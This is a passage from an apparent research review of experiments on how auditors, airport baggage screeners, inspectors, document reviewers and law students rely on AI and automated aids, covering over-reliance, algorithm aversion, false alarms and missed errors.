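Auditors' reliance on an AI system may also depend on whether it is static or learning. A static system applies the same rules and weights until someone changes them, while a learning system revises its own as new data arrive. Learning systems might cope better with changing conditions, but their conclusions are harder to explain in an audit file. In *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, a draft of a paper since published in *The Accounting Review*, Ulla and Commerford (2023) tested which kind auditors rely on more.

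The 100 auditors in the first experiment had an average of 7.5 years' experience. The fictional client, an oil and gas company, owned a patent on drilling technology and had reduced the patent's value in its accounts by $13.2 million. The audit firm's software projected slower growth in income from the patent and calculated that the reduction should be $10.5 million larger. Some participants read that the software was a static system, and others read that it was a learning system. They also saw four forecasts of natural gas prices, which were either volatile and far apart or fairly steady. The average forecast for each year was the same in both versions.

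| Gas price forecasts | Learning system | Static system |
|---|---|---|
| Volatile and far apart | $6.6 million (63%) | $5.0 million (47%) |
| Steady | $5.7 million (55%) | $6.7 million (64%) |

The percentages are again average weights, here out of $10.5 million. Under high uncertainty, auditors gave the learning system more weight than the static one. Under low uncertainty, they gave the static system slightly more weight, but that difference could easily be chance. Even the evidence for the first difference is weak, since chance would produce a gap that large in the predicted direction 6% of the time. Because gas prices rose sharply during data collection in 2021, the researchers adjusted the results for how closely each auditor had followed the market.

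In a second experiment, 145 online participants with business degrees estimated the patent's value, then saw the software's figure and could revise their estimates. With volatile forecasts, they moved 75% of the way towards the learning system's figure and 63% of the way towards the static system's. With steady forecasts, they moved 62% and 64% of the way, respectively.

Auditors and online participants therefore both preferred learning systems under uncertainty, but uncertainty seems to have made auditors rely less on the static system, whereas it made the online participants rely more on the learning one. Ulla and Commerford suggest that people who had produced their own estimate felt attached to it and deferred only to a system that seemed especially suited to the task.

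Neither experiment can establish how much weight participants should have given the software. In the second, the software's figure was always 20% below the participant's first estimate, so someone who started at $10 million saw $8 million and someone who started at $20 million saw $16 million. Moving towards the figure therefore showed deference, regardless of accuracy. It may also be reasonable to prefer a learning system when conditions are changing, especially as participants in that group read that the system could improve over time. In Gies Business' *Study* (2025), Ulla concludes that how a firm describes its system can significantly influence how far people rely on it. A description can do that whether or not the system is accurate, so a firm that wants its auditors to rely on a tool appropriately also has to give them evidence of how often it has been right.

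### Data tests that someone else developed

Auditors also use data analytic tests, which search a client's records for signs of error or fraud, such as sales that grow much faster than deliveries. Often one person develops a test and another inherits it. *Inheriting Versus Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism* (Li, Brazel and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when such a test finds a warning sign of fraud.

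Some auditors in the experiment had helped develop the test, some inherited it with little explanation, and some inherited it with a short memo on how others had developed it. Those who inherited it without the memo were less likely to act on the warning than those who had helped develop it. In the group with the memo, 34% said the warning called for more work, which was substantially more than in the group without the memo but fewer than among the developers (NC State, 2025).

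Li and colleagues attribute the difference to psychological ownership, the feeling that something is one's own. Auditors who inherited the test felt less ownership of it, and this statistically accounted for their weaker response. The memo may also have given auditors better grounds for taking the warning seriously, because it told them what had gone into the test. A memo about the test's history that gave no information about its quality would help separate the two explanations.

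Ignoring a warning can be sensible if the test raises many false alarms. In *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions*, Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) studied how auditors respond to tools with different false-alarm rates. But a test's false-alarm rate is the same no matter who receives the warning, so it cannot by itself justify a weaker response from an auditor who inherited the test.

### Generative AI and the next task

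Automation might also affect the work that auditors later do without AI. *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, a research plan by Holmstrom and Peters, proposes two experiments to test this. They predict that handing work to generative AI will reduce auditors' sense of control, competence and connection with colleagues, which will lower their motivation and the quality of their later judgements. There seem to be no published results yet.

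In the first planned experiment, junior auditors examine a bank's expected loan losses, either by themselves or with a chatbot doing most of the work and the auditors documenting the outcome. They then answer questions about their motivation and take a short test of whether they question a tempting wrong answer. Both groups spend the same time on the task and examine about the same number of loans, so neither tiredness nor the amount of work should explain a difference between them.

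The second experiment involves more senior auditors. After the same loan task, half of them rank reasons for finding their work rewarding, and the other half rank something irrelevant. Everyone then assesses a different bank's loan losses without AI. Some problems are easy to see, such as those in the description of market conditions. Auditors can find others only by connecting separate facts, such as the returns on one type of property and developments in the area where the bank's properties are. If automation harms later work by reducing motivation, ranking the reasons their work is rewarding should help most among auditors who had used the chatbot.

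The researchers plan to include about 120 auditors in each experiment, or 30 in each of the second experiment's four groups. Groups that small would reveal a large effect but could easily miss a moderate one. The researchers chose a loan task that the chatbot can complete without human intervention, so the experiments will measure only whether using a chatbot affects what auditors do next, not how well they catch its mistakes.

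Unlike the typical case experiment, this one would record how auditors check the evidence. The software would log how long each auditor spends on each piece of information in the second case, and the researchers would count the valid requests for further evidence. These measures would help them tell whether an auditor who missed a problem had skipped the page on local property markets or had read it without connecting it to the other information.

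### Misreading or reduced checking?

Where there is no such log, the classification depends on what the auditors had in front of them and what they reported afterwards.

| Result | Likely kind of error | Record that would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Less weight for an AI system's evidence than for specialists' | Probably misreading | Whether each auditor could recall that the bank had left out the third index |
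| Less weight for AI-based advice after writing about weak skills | Misreading | Eye movements or recall, to confirm that both groups read the advice equally closely |
| Different weights for learning and static systems | Undetermined, and possibly no error | Each system's past accuracy in steady and volatile conditions |
| No further work after a warning from an inherited test | Reduced checking, for an undetermined reason | Whether the auditor noticed the warning, and how likely they thought fraud was |

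Testing recall would be especially useful in the bank case. If auditors remember the missing index and still propose a small adjustment, they have discounted evidence they knew about, like the one student in the capsule experiment who understood the contradictory readings and followed the aid anyway. Auditors who don't remember it may have skimmed the firm's report because it came from a machine. Commerford and colleagues asked afterwards about the source of the evidence and the bank's method, so their results don't show which of these happened.

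The inherited test led auditors to check less, as they stopped before looking for the evidence behind the warning. They may still have stopped because of a mistake of judgement. An auditor who noticed the warning but thought it harmless needs to understand the test better, while one who thought it serious but left it to others needs clearer responsibility for following it up.

### Do auditors trust AI too little or too much?

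Most of these results suggest that auditors rely too little on AI, while the warnings from regulators and the experiments on automation bias point to over-reliance. Commerford and colleagues note, however, that regulators have criticised auditors for relying too little on human specialists.

The two sets of findings conflict less than they appear to, because each experiment could detect only one kind of mistake. In the bank and discount-rate cases, the firm's evidence was sound, so auditors could err only by giving it too little weight. In the capsule experiments, researchers measured what people did when the aid was wrong, so the main risk was following it. Suppose an auditor accepts 60% of an AI tool's suggestions, whether they are right or wrong. Researchers who tested only right suggestions would see the auditor reject 40% of them and might report algorithm aversion, while researchers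 who tested only wrong ones would see the auditor accept 60% and might report automation bias. Neither experiment would show that the auditor cannot tell good suggestions from bad ones.

Algorithm aversion means giving AI less weight than a human adviser, while under-reliance means giving it less weight than its accuracy warrants. If a tool's accuracy warrants a weight of 20%, auditors who give it 40% and a human specialist 70% show algorithm aversion but also over-rely on the tool.

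The tasks also differ in which decision is easier. In the capsule, following the aid took one click, while rejecting it meant diagnosing the fault oneself. In the audit cases, the AI's evidence supported an adjustment that the client's managers opposed, so following it meant arguing with them. People who preferred the easier course would therefore seem too trusting in the capsule and too distrustful in the audit. This preference can't fully explain the difference, because following the human specialists would have led to the same argument, yet auditors gave their evidence more weight. It may still explain why even auditors with the specialists' evidence adjusted by much less than the full $28 million.

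Firms that worry only about resistance to AI tools could make over-reliance on them worse. Koreff and Perreault (2023), in *Is Sophistication Always Better?*, point out that a firm may promote a tool's sophistication to win over reluctant staff, and examine how this affects auditors' judgement. In the office block example, an AI tool overlooks the departing tenant, as the managers did, and values the building similarly. Accepting the tool's estimate would be easy but wrong. The bank, patent and discount-rate cases all involved advice that contradicted the managers, so they don't show how auditors respond to a tool that wrongly agrees with the client.

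## Experiments in safety inspection

Auditors in the case experiments had all the evidence on a few pages. A baggage screener or factory inspector may have it all in one image, but a threat or defect can be a small shape among hundreds of harmless ones. Inspection therefore has two stages. The inspector first searches for anything suspicious, then decides whether what they found is a real threat or defect.

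### Search, then decision

A screener who stops searching before looking at the weapon makes a reduced-checking error, while one who looks at it and judges it harmless makes a misreading error. Screeners may have to stop early because many airports allow them only 15 seconds per image.

Screeners can stop searching a bag once they find a weapon, but if there is none, they have to decide when to give up. An aid that reports no threat might lead them to give up sooner. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, tested this with 45 people who were new to the task. Each X-ray image appeared in full for a fifth of a second and then turned grey. Participants had to uncover it piece by piece with a mouse, so the software recorded how much of each bag they had inspected. For half of the images, a simulated aid indicated whether the bag contained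 a gun or knife. It flagged 29 of every 30 bags that did and 8 of every 30 that did not.

With the aid, participants uncovered less of a harmless bag before clearing it. They found 90% of the weapons with or without the aid. Their false alarm rate rose from 13% to 17% with it, probably because they accepted some of the aid's false alarms. But the aid missed only two weapons per participant, so the experiment can't show how much a shorter search matters when the aid misses a weapon.

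Participants also searched where they expected to find weapons. In each half of the experiment, 70% of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. Participants who had ten seconds per bag found weapons equally well in all four quarters, but for those who had five seconds, the detection rate was 4.8 percentage points lower in the other three quarters.

### Why rare threats get missed

Real bombs are extremely rare at checkpoints, which affects both how screeners judge what they see and how long they search. Suppose a certain shape is 50 times more likely to appear in a bag with a bomb than in one without. If half of all bags contained bombs, Bayes' rule would give a bag with this shape a 98% chance of containing one. If one bag in 100 did, the chance would be 34%. That is still ample reason to open the bag, but a screener who stops a bag only when a bomb is more likely than not will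 clear it. Screeners also search for less time when bombs are rare, because searching longer hardly ever finds anything.

Many airports counter this with threat image projection. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, and the screener gets feedback on whether they caught it. According to CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from a Zurich research centre that also develops software for training screeners, projection raises the share of bags that seem to contain a prohibited item to about 2–4%. Projection usually runs during routine screening, so the higher prevalence is part of screeners' normal working conditions.

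Projection also measures performance. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Riz à Porta and colleagues found that screeners at one airport caught 88% of the projected threats. That figure may overstate their performance, since screeners considered about a third of the projected images badly placed or unrealistic. But even if they caught every threat in those images, they still caught about 82% of the rest. Most of the faulty images showed trays with loose items; 65% of tray images had a fault, compared with 8% of bag images.

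### Screeners and students with the same aid

Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, compared 30 certified screeners with 30 students. Each person judged 265 grey X-ray images, half of which contained a gun or knife. Half of each group could switch on an aid that either announced a possible weapon or put a frame around it. The aid flagged every bag that contained a weapon, but it also flagged some harmless bags and sometimes framed the wrong object. The paper reports average sensitivity (*d′*) and criterion, which correspond to roughly these rates:

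| Group | Hits without aid | Hits with aid | False alarms without aid | False alarms with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 76% | 84% | 6% | 9% |
| Students | 48% | 67% | 11% | 15% |

The aid made students better at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones (*d′* rose from 1.15 to 1.49). The screeners' *d′* barely changed (2.29 and 2.33), so the aid mainly made them more willing to call a bag dangerous. The lower criterion that Chavaillaz and colleagues report means that the screeners' hits and false alarms both rose, although they describe a fall in both in their discussion.

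Screeners who used the aid rejected 76% of the bags it flagged, and students rejected 58%, although both groups rated it about equally trustworthy. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that experience helped the screeners judge how reliable the aid was. But the screeners' greater skill at spotting weapons could explain the gap on its own. If three quarters of the flagged bags contained a weapon, screeners without the aid would have rejected about 59% of them, and students about 39%. On that estimate, the aid raised both groups' rejection rates by a similar amount. The share of alarms that people act on is therefore a poor measure of deference unless researchers also know what those people would have done without the aid.

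### True alarms that screeners ignore

People who have experienced many false alarms begin to ignore alarms, including true ones. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, studied it with 122 airport screeners. (Hügli's name also appears as Huegli.) A simulated explosives detector drew red frames on X-ray images, and screeners decided whether each bag needed a further search. There were three versions of the detector. One resembled the machines then in use, another raised fewer false alarms but missed more explosives, and the third imitated a machine that was active for only a quarter of bags. CASRA gives these figures:

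| Detector | Explosives framed | Harmless bags framed | Frames that were right | Frames that screeners acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like those in use | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Active for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

Screeners acted on frames about as often as the frames were right, which is a poor rule for deciding which bags to search. When 30% of frames are right, searching ten framed bags finds three explosives on average. A screener who searches only three of the ten must pick exactly the right three to find all the explosives. The screeners acted on true alarms more often than on false ones, so they were not choosing at random, but with the first detector they still ignored about half of the true alarms for bare explosives.

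Bare explosives lack the wires, battery and detonator of a complete bomb and often look like a harmless lump of organic material. Screeners recognised complete bombs much more easily and found 79–88% of them, even with the detector that framed only 21% of explosives.

A frame shows the screener where to look, so ignoring a true alarm is mostly a decision error. The image may not be clear enough to identify an explosive, but the screener only has to decide whether the bag needs a search, and the frame and the detector's record are enough evidence for that. By this standard, ignoring a true alarm is a misreading error.

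Most alarms at a real checkpoint are false. CASRA estimates that 1–2% of images at checkpoints contain explosives, nearly all of them simulated. If 100 of 10,000 bags contained explosives, the first detector would frame 86 of them and 1,980 harmless bags, so only 4% of the framed bags would contain explosives. Screeners can therefore learn that a detector's alarms mean very little, even when it has a good hit rate.

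### Threats that the aid does not mark

A detector's high hit rate can cause the opposite problem, omission errors, in which screeners miss threats that the detector has not framed. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, measured both problems with 98 screeners and bombs concealed in electronic devices such as laptops. One group viewed the devices in separate trays without an aid. A second group viewed the same kind of trays with a simulated detector, and a third used the detector on bags with the devices still inside, which made the images harder to read. The detector framed 12 of the 16 bombs and 9% of the harmless images.

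| | Devices in trays | Devices left in bags |
|---|---|---|
| Framed bombs that screeners caught | 58% | 46% |
| Unframed bombs that screeners caught | 40% | 18% |
| All bombs that screeners caught | 54% | 39% |
| Bombs that the detector framed | 75% | 75% |

The third row follows from the two above it. Screeners with the detector's help caught fewer bombs than the detector would have caught alone. On these figures, about one in seven of the framed images that screeners cleared in the tray group contained a bomb, as did about one in six in the bag group.

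When devices were in trays, screeners still caught significantly more bombs with the detector than without it, but the detector also nearly doubled the false-alarm rate. Leaving the devices in the bags halved that rate, because screeners cleared more of the harder images, whether or not they showed a bomb.

Huegli and colleagues attribute the missed unframed bombs to over-reliance on the detector, but comparison with the unaided group suggests it played a smaller role. The unaided group missed more than 46% of the bombs, while screeners with the detector missed 60% of the unframed bombs in trays. If those bombs were no harder to see than the others, over-reliance accounts for at most 14 of the 60 percentage points. For devices left in bags, where screeners missed 82%, there was no unaided group for comparison. Some reliance on the absence of a frame was also sensible, because only about 1%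 of the unframed images contained a bomb, compared with 26% of the framed ones.

Neither this experiment nor the one with three detectors recorded eye movements, so screeners could have missed an unframed bomb either because they didn't look at it or because they looked and didn't recognise it. The detector's misses mattered less when screeners could recognise the threat themselves. In a later experiment, where bombs were not concealed in devices, the detector again framed only 75% of them but screeners caught at least 90%, so they must have caught at least 60% of the unframed ones.

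Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, analysed results from 99 screeners who looked for bombs, guns and knives in bags with a simulated detector that put frames around suspected explosives only. Each screener saw 32 wrong frames. For one group, every wrong frame was on a bag without any prohibited item. For another, every wrong frame marked something harmless in a bag that had a gun or knife elsewhere. A third group saw half of each kind.

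Screeners missed more knives when some frames marked the wrong part of a dangerous bag. The difference was about 8 points for knives and smaller for guns, which are larger and easier to recognise. The third group did no better with knives than the second, even though it saw only half as many misplaced frames. The researchers think the second group may have learned that a wrong frame meant something else was in the bag, whereas the third group could not rely on that.

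One explanation is that some screeners stopped searching once they had dealt with the frame. Missing the knife would then be a reduced-checking error that the aid caused, even though the aid could not detect knives. Response times did not differ between the groups, which neither confirms nor rules this out. Huegli and colleagues recommend eye tracking to test whether a misplaced frame cuts the search short or makes people worse at recognising what they see.

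### Searching every marked bag

If screeners dismiss too many true alarms, an airport can have the machine automatically send every marked bag to a second screener for a search. Most countries already do this, according to CASRA, and only some leave the decision to the person at the X-ray screen. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) found that automatic referral led to better detection than either letting screeners judge the alarms or working without a detector. The false-alarm rate was slightly higher, but still acceptable for an airport. Screeners with less than a year's experience benefited substantially from the detector for both complete bombs and bare explosives.

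Automatic referral would have raised the share of bombs in electronic devices that were caught from 54% to 85% for trays and from 39% to 80% for bags. This assumes that the second search finds every bomb and that screeners inspect unframed images as they did before. They might well search those images less if they no longer had to judge the alarms. Referral also means a second search for at least the 9% of harmless images that the detector framed.

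Most of these studies concern older X-ray machines that photograph a bag from one or two angles. CASRA expected computed tomography scanners, which build a three-dimensional image, to reduce false alarms to below 5%. It estimated that airports could search that share of bags without extra staff. CASRA's *News & Newsletter* reported in 2022 that operators could also upgrade X-ray and tomography machines with software that detects other prohibited items.

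Better detectors reduce the work that referral creates, but they do not remove the cause of the cry-wolf effect. If a scanner frames 80% of explosives and 5% of harmless bags, and one bag in 100 contains explosives, 86% of its frames are still false alarms. The researchers simulated the detectors, so their results show how screeners react to particular error rates, whatever technology produces them. But threats were much more common in the experiments than at a checkpoint. Explosives appeared in 4% of images in the experiment with electronic devices and 12% in the one with misplaced frames. Huegli and colleagues expect misplaced frames to do more harm in ordinary work, where threats are rarer.

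### Decision aids in materials testing

Non-destructive testing uses methods such as ultrasound to look for cracks and other flaws without damaging a component. Inspectors in the nuclear industry use it on parts whose failure could be catastrophic. Here too, most parts are sound. *Effect of feedback and variation in inspection reliability* describes the work as technically demanding but tedious and repetitive, since inspectors must stay alert for flaws they seldom see.

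Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, examined how an automated aid affects inspectors' work. Participants evaluated test data to find defects and estimate their size. Describing the aid as highly reliable did not change how well participants thought it performed. They agreed with some of its mistakes and rejected some of its correct results, and their final size estimates were less reliable than the aid's own.

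Bertović links participants' acceptance of the aid's mistakes to automation bias, which led them to verify less, and to a reluctance to take risks. Participants may have rejected correct results because they misunderstood the task. If so, the same people made both kinds of error with the same aid, and telling them to trust it less would have led them to reject more correct results. The aid predates current AI systems, and these explanations are less certain than the finding that people used it badly.

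A second inspector is another common safeguard. First inspectors who knew that someone else would repeat the inspection worked as hard as those who worked alone, although Bertović had expected them to make less effort. Second inspectors who heard that their predecessor was more experienced did better, although Bertović had expected them to do worse. Bertović mentions limitations of the method as one possible reason for both unexpected results, so they are weak evidence that a second check is always independent and thorough.

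Newer research uses machine learning to interpret the test data. *Human machine collaborative automation strategies for ultrasonic phased array data analysis* (Tunukovic, McKnight and colleagues, 2025) covers ways for people and software to share the analysis of ultrasonic scans of carbon-fibre aircraft parts. Dividing the work settles which scans people look at, but leaves open how well they judge those scans and how many of the software's mistakes they catch.

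### Heatmaps in an electronics factory

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested advice from an actual AI system at a Siemens factory. They had 48 factory workers inspect images of electronic products for missing, wrong or faulty components. Each worker had 35 minutes for 200 images and could compare each image with a picture of a faultless product. All the workers saw the AI's score for each image, from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). Workers in one of the two conditions also saw a heatmap, which coloured the regions where the AI located a possible defect.

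| | Defects found | Sound products rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Workers with the score only | 82.0% | 4.8% |
| Workers with the score and heatmap | 93.0% | 0.4% |
| AI alone | 92.9% | 1.7% |

The paper reports the share of defects found and the balanced accuracy, which is the average of that share and the share of sound products accepted. The last column is calculated from those two figures.

Workers who had only the score missed 18% of defects, while the AI alone missed 7.1%, so most of the defects these workers missed were ones the AI had correctly identified. A low score indicates that something is wrong but not where. A worker who searches the image and overlooks the defect may reasonably conclude that the AI is mistaken.

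The heatmap also helped when the AI was wrong. Workers who saw the heatmap overruled 96.9% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for those who didn't. Dust or a change in lighting can mislead the AI, and workers can easily dismiss a coloured patch over a speck of dust. Both groups took about five seconds per image, so the improvement did not come from spending longer on each one. Without eye tracking, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from finding defects and how much from judging them better. The experiment also had no group working without AI, so the effect of the score by itself is unknown.

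Senoner and colleagues repeated the comparison with 113 radiologists who looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays, and the heatmap had a different effect. Radiologists found 90.4% of lesions with or without it, but false alarms fell from about 32% to 23% of the images without lesions when they had it. With the heatmap, they also followed more of the AI's correct predictions (82.1% instead of 72.4%) but overruled fewer of its wrong ones (50.8% instead of 57.7%).

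The heatmap made factory workers better at catching the AI's mistakes, but it made radiologists more willing to accept the AI's predictions, including some wrong ones. This may be because a missing component is obvious once someone points to the empty space, particularly next to a picture of a faultless product, while a faint shadow on a lung can remain ambiguous however long a radiologist looks at it.

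## Experiments in compliance and document review

Compliance reviewers mostly check statements against documents, rather than searching images as screeners and factory inspectors do, and a table or page often shows who was right. Beck and colleagues published the largest experiment on this kind of work, the one on emissions figures, in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026. They planted several kinds of mistake and varied how much work it took to object to a figure.

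### Eight versions of one task

Each of the 2,784 participants checked the same ten tables, each with one figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers randomly assigned participants to eight groups, one for each combination of three choices:

- Participants who marked a figure incorrect either did or did not have to type the right one.
- The figures for the first three tables were either all right or all wrong.
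- Participants either could or could not win a bonus of 75 pence, which went to the most accurate tenth.

The first three tables served only to create an impression of the AI, so the results cover the other seven. The researchers registered their predictions in advance. They also surveyed 3,187 people about their attitudes to AI and automation, and waited a week before inviting them to what looked like an unrelated task. Of the participants, 1,230 came from this survey. Beck and colleagues found the following:

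| Condition or attitude | Wrong figures accepted | Right figures rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to type the right figure | More | Fewer | 68%, against 66% without the requirement |
| Saw three wrong figures first | No clear change | Slightly more, perhaps by chance | No clear change |
| Could win a bonus | No clear change | Slightly more | No clear change |
| Favourable attitude to AI | More | Fewer | Lower |

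### The effort of objecting

The typing requirement is direct evidence that effort affects review decisions. Participants with and without it saw the same tables, figures and rules; the requirement only made answering "incorrect" more work than answering "correct". If every error came from misunderstanding the evidence, the extra work would not have changed anyone's answer. A similar effect occurs in surveys, where respondents learn that certain answers lead to follow-up questions and start to avoid them.

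The requirement nevertheless raised accuracy by two points, because participants also rejected fewer correct figures. Since four of the seven figures were wrong and more of those got through, rejections of correct figures must have fallen by roughly five points or more. Accuracy did not change in a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes and time spent. Participants seem to have demanded more evidence before they objected. In an office where few suggestions are wrong, such a requirement could raise measured accuracy further, even though the extra wrong figures that got through might do far more harm than the mistaken rejections it prevented.

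The experiment does not show what participants did differently. Some may have looked at the table less carefully once they knew that objecting meant more work. Others may have seen that the figure was wrong but accepted it to avoid typing, which counts as a misreading error even though they understood the table. A third group may have tried to find the right figure and realised that the AI's was correct, which would explain the fall in mistaken rejections.

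Beck and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having one group judge the figures and another correct those that the first group rejects. Rejecting a figure would then be as easy as accepting it. But if having to find the right figure kept people from rejecting correct ones, the change would remove that safeguard.

### Early mistakes, a small bonus and time

Three wrong figures at the start made no clear difference to later answers, whereas students in the capsule experiment checked more after they had seen the aid fail. Feedback may explain the contrast. The capsule's warning light showed when a repair was wrong, but Beck and colleagues describe no feedback after each table, so participants could learn from the early mistakes only if they noticed them. The researchers offer two other explanations: participants may already have had firm beliefs about AI, or they may have judged each figure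 separately.

The bonus was a weak test of whether higher stakes improve review. One participant in ten received 75 pence, an average of 7.5 pence per participant, or about 4% of the £1.95 basic pay. Participants may also have thought the bonus was out of reach or already been doing their best. An earlier version of the analysis, in Beck's *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), found that people with both the bonus and the typing requirement objected less than the separate effects would predict, which Beck calls difficult to interpret.

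The time participants spent suggests how many errors more effort could have prevented. Beck estimates that the odds of accepting a wrong figure were 42–48% lower for the slower three quarters of participants than for the fastest quarter. But the second-fastest quarter did almost as well as the slowest. The fastest participants probably skipped some checks, while extra time made little difference for the rest. Many of the slower participants' errors were therefore probably misreading errors, which fits the low catch rate for figures that broke one of the task's rules. However, participants chose their own pace, so faster participants may have differed in other ways.

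In one test, Lijo had an AI reviewer compare briefs with company accounts. The reviewer caught 32% of the defective drafts when it could look up one line, 48% with three lines and all of them with the full nine, so more checking was enough to catch these defects. Deciding whether a figure covers the whole company, by contrast, requires the reviewer to understand a rule.

### When scepticism about AI helps

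In Beck's analysis, the half of participants who viewed AI more favourably had 38% higher odds of accepting a wrong figure from it than the more sceptical half. Time spent and some demographic differences were more strongly associated with accepting wrong figures than attitudes were, although Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance. Attitudes may also be correlated with other traits that affect performance, such as knowledge of accounting.

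Sceptics were more accurate partly because so many of the figures were wrong. For the model's reference group, Beck's estimates imply that sceptics rejected about 7 more of every 100 wrong figures than enthusiasts did, and about 3 more of every 100 right ones. Sceptics are therefore more accurate only if more than about 27% of figures are wrong, and in the experiment 57% were. With a tool that is right 95% of the time, enthusiasts would be more accurate, though they would still miss more of the mistakes. An employer who wants to catch rare but serious mistakes might still reasonably prefer the sceptics.

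### Court files with cited evidence

All the participants in the emissions experiment saw AI suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether the suggestions helped. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) compared reviewers with and without an AI tool. A default judgment is a ruling for the party that brought a case when the other party does not respond. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County handles as many as 30,000 requests a year for them in debt cases, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each request. The researchers examined 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment and found that 4% had defects serious enough to rule one out.

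Their tool checks each case against a list of legal requirements. For each requirement, it retrieves the four or ten most relevant pages from a file of about 55. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then picks out quotations and tables. Ordinary software searches the file for each passage, replaces the model's version with the original wording, and discards anything it can't find. The model then writes its recommendation, "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation that links to the passages. The reviewer can open the original page and see the passage highlighted. This ensures that a quotation comes from the file, but not that it is the right passage or that no other page contradicts it.

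The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the tool. Each student reviewed 12 cases against seven requirements, with a limit of ten minutes per case. Average accuracy was about 88% without the tool and 5.3 percentage points higher with it. Students with the tool also spent 26% less time per requirement on average. For the five requirements with statistically clear savings, time fell by between 24% and 34%.

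The researchers report accuracy and related percentages, from which one can calculate the number of errors. Each group made 204 case reviews, and five of the requirements had at least one defect:

| Requirement | Defects | Missed without tool | Missed with tool | Wrongly rejected without tool | Wrongly rejected with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim made in time | 32 | 3 | 1 | 42 | 23 |
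| Debtor's address | 19 | 6 | 7 | 25 | 9 |
| Request matches the original complaint | 18 | 7 | 1 | 13 | 18 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 3 | 2 | 26 | 9 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| Total | 89 | 22 | 14 | 128 | 70 |

Most of the improvement came from fewer needless objections. Missed defects also fell, but the numbers are small and the time limit may have contributed. When the ten minutes ran out, the website marked any unanswered requirement as satisfied, which would have led to more missed defects among students who worked more slowly.

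Court staff might benefit in a different way, because they object much less than the students did. The court had rejected none of a random sample of 92 requests on these grounds, although six had serious defects. The court's attorneys also have less time per case and no standard checklist like the students'. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court, which could also show whether reviewers come to rely on the tool more as they get used to it.

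The tool helped most when students had to search several pages for a specific fact, such as the date of the last payment. When comparing the request with the original complaint, they already knew where to look, and the tool barely changed their overall accuracy. Students with the tool caught six more defects in that comparison but wrongly rejected five more sound requests.

### When the court tool was wrong

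About 7% of the tool's recommendations were wrong. Students who used it caught most of these mistakes but accepted some that students without it avoided. They still gained more from following correct recommendations than they lost from these errors.

Averaged over the seven requirements, the tool alone was right about 93% of the time and students with the tool about 94%, a difference that could be due to chance. When comparing the request with the complaint, students with the tool were slightly less accurate than the tool alone. The result supports giving reviewers this tool, but it is weak evidence that a reviewer makes the tool's recommendations much safer.

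The experiment by Worledge and colleagues also doesn't show how much the citations contributed, because no group saw recommendations without them. They recorded decisions, time and confidence, but do not report how often students opened the cited pages. A student who accepted a wrong recommendation may have ignored the quotation, or read it and thought it sufficient. Citations also support some conclusions better than others. A quotation can prove that a sworn statement contains a payment date, but establishing that no other document gives a different date takes a wider search.

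### Noticing a mistake without acting on it

A reviewer can also recognise a mistake and leave the record unchanged. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos on ten criteria, from factual accuracy to pacing, using a five-point scale. They first rated every video by themselves, then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, recorded how far they agreed with each score, and could revise their own. The researchers told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that some of its scores had been deliberately changed by at least two points. The analysis covers 26 of these planted errors.

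Experts clearly disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's accurate scores. They noticed 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. But they revised only 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error. With 12 experts and 26 errors, that is about 66 revisions, compared with about 137 cases in which an expert spotted the error, so experts left their own rating unchanged in at least half of those cases.

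That was the right response if the expert's own rating was accurate, but many ratings were not. Where the researchers had not altered the AI's scores, the experts' first ratings differed from the reference by an average of 0.87 points. Yet the experts revised only 17% of their ratings where the AI was accurate, so they seem to have been reluctant to revise at all. Where the researchers had planted errors, some of the revisions moved towards the wrong score.

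This reluctance would do more harm in an office where the tool's figure stands unless the reviewer changes it, because a reviewer who doubted the figure but did nothing would let the mistake through. Better evidence would not help much, since the reviewer has already noticed the problem. The office would need an easy way to record doubts and someone to follow them up. In the emissions experiment, some participants may have accepted figures they doubted because objecting required typing.

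After the experts saw the AI's scores, their average error on the scores that the researchers had not changed fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. Dong and colleagues had no group that rated the videos twice without AI, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The researcher who set the reference ratings had also seen the AI's comments. When the team used only the experts' first ratings as the reference, the improvement shrank to 0.05 to 0.10 points.

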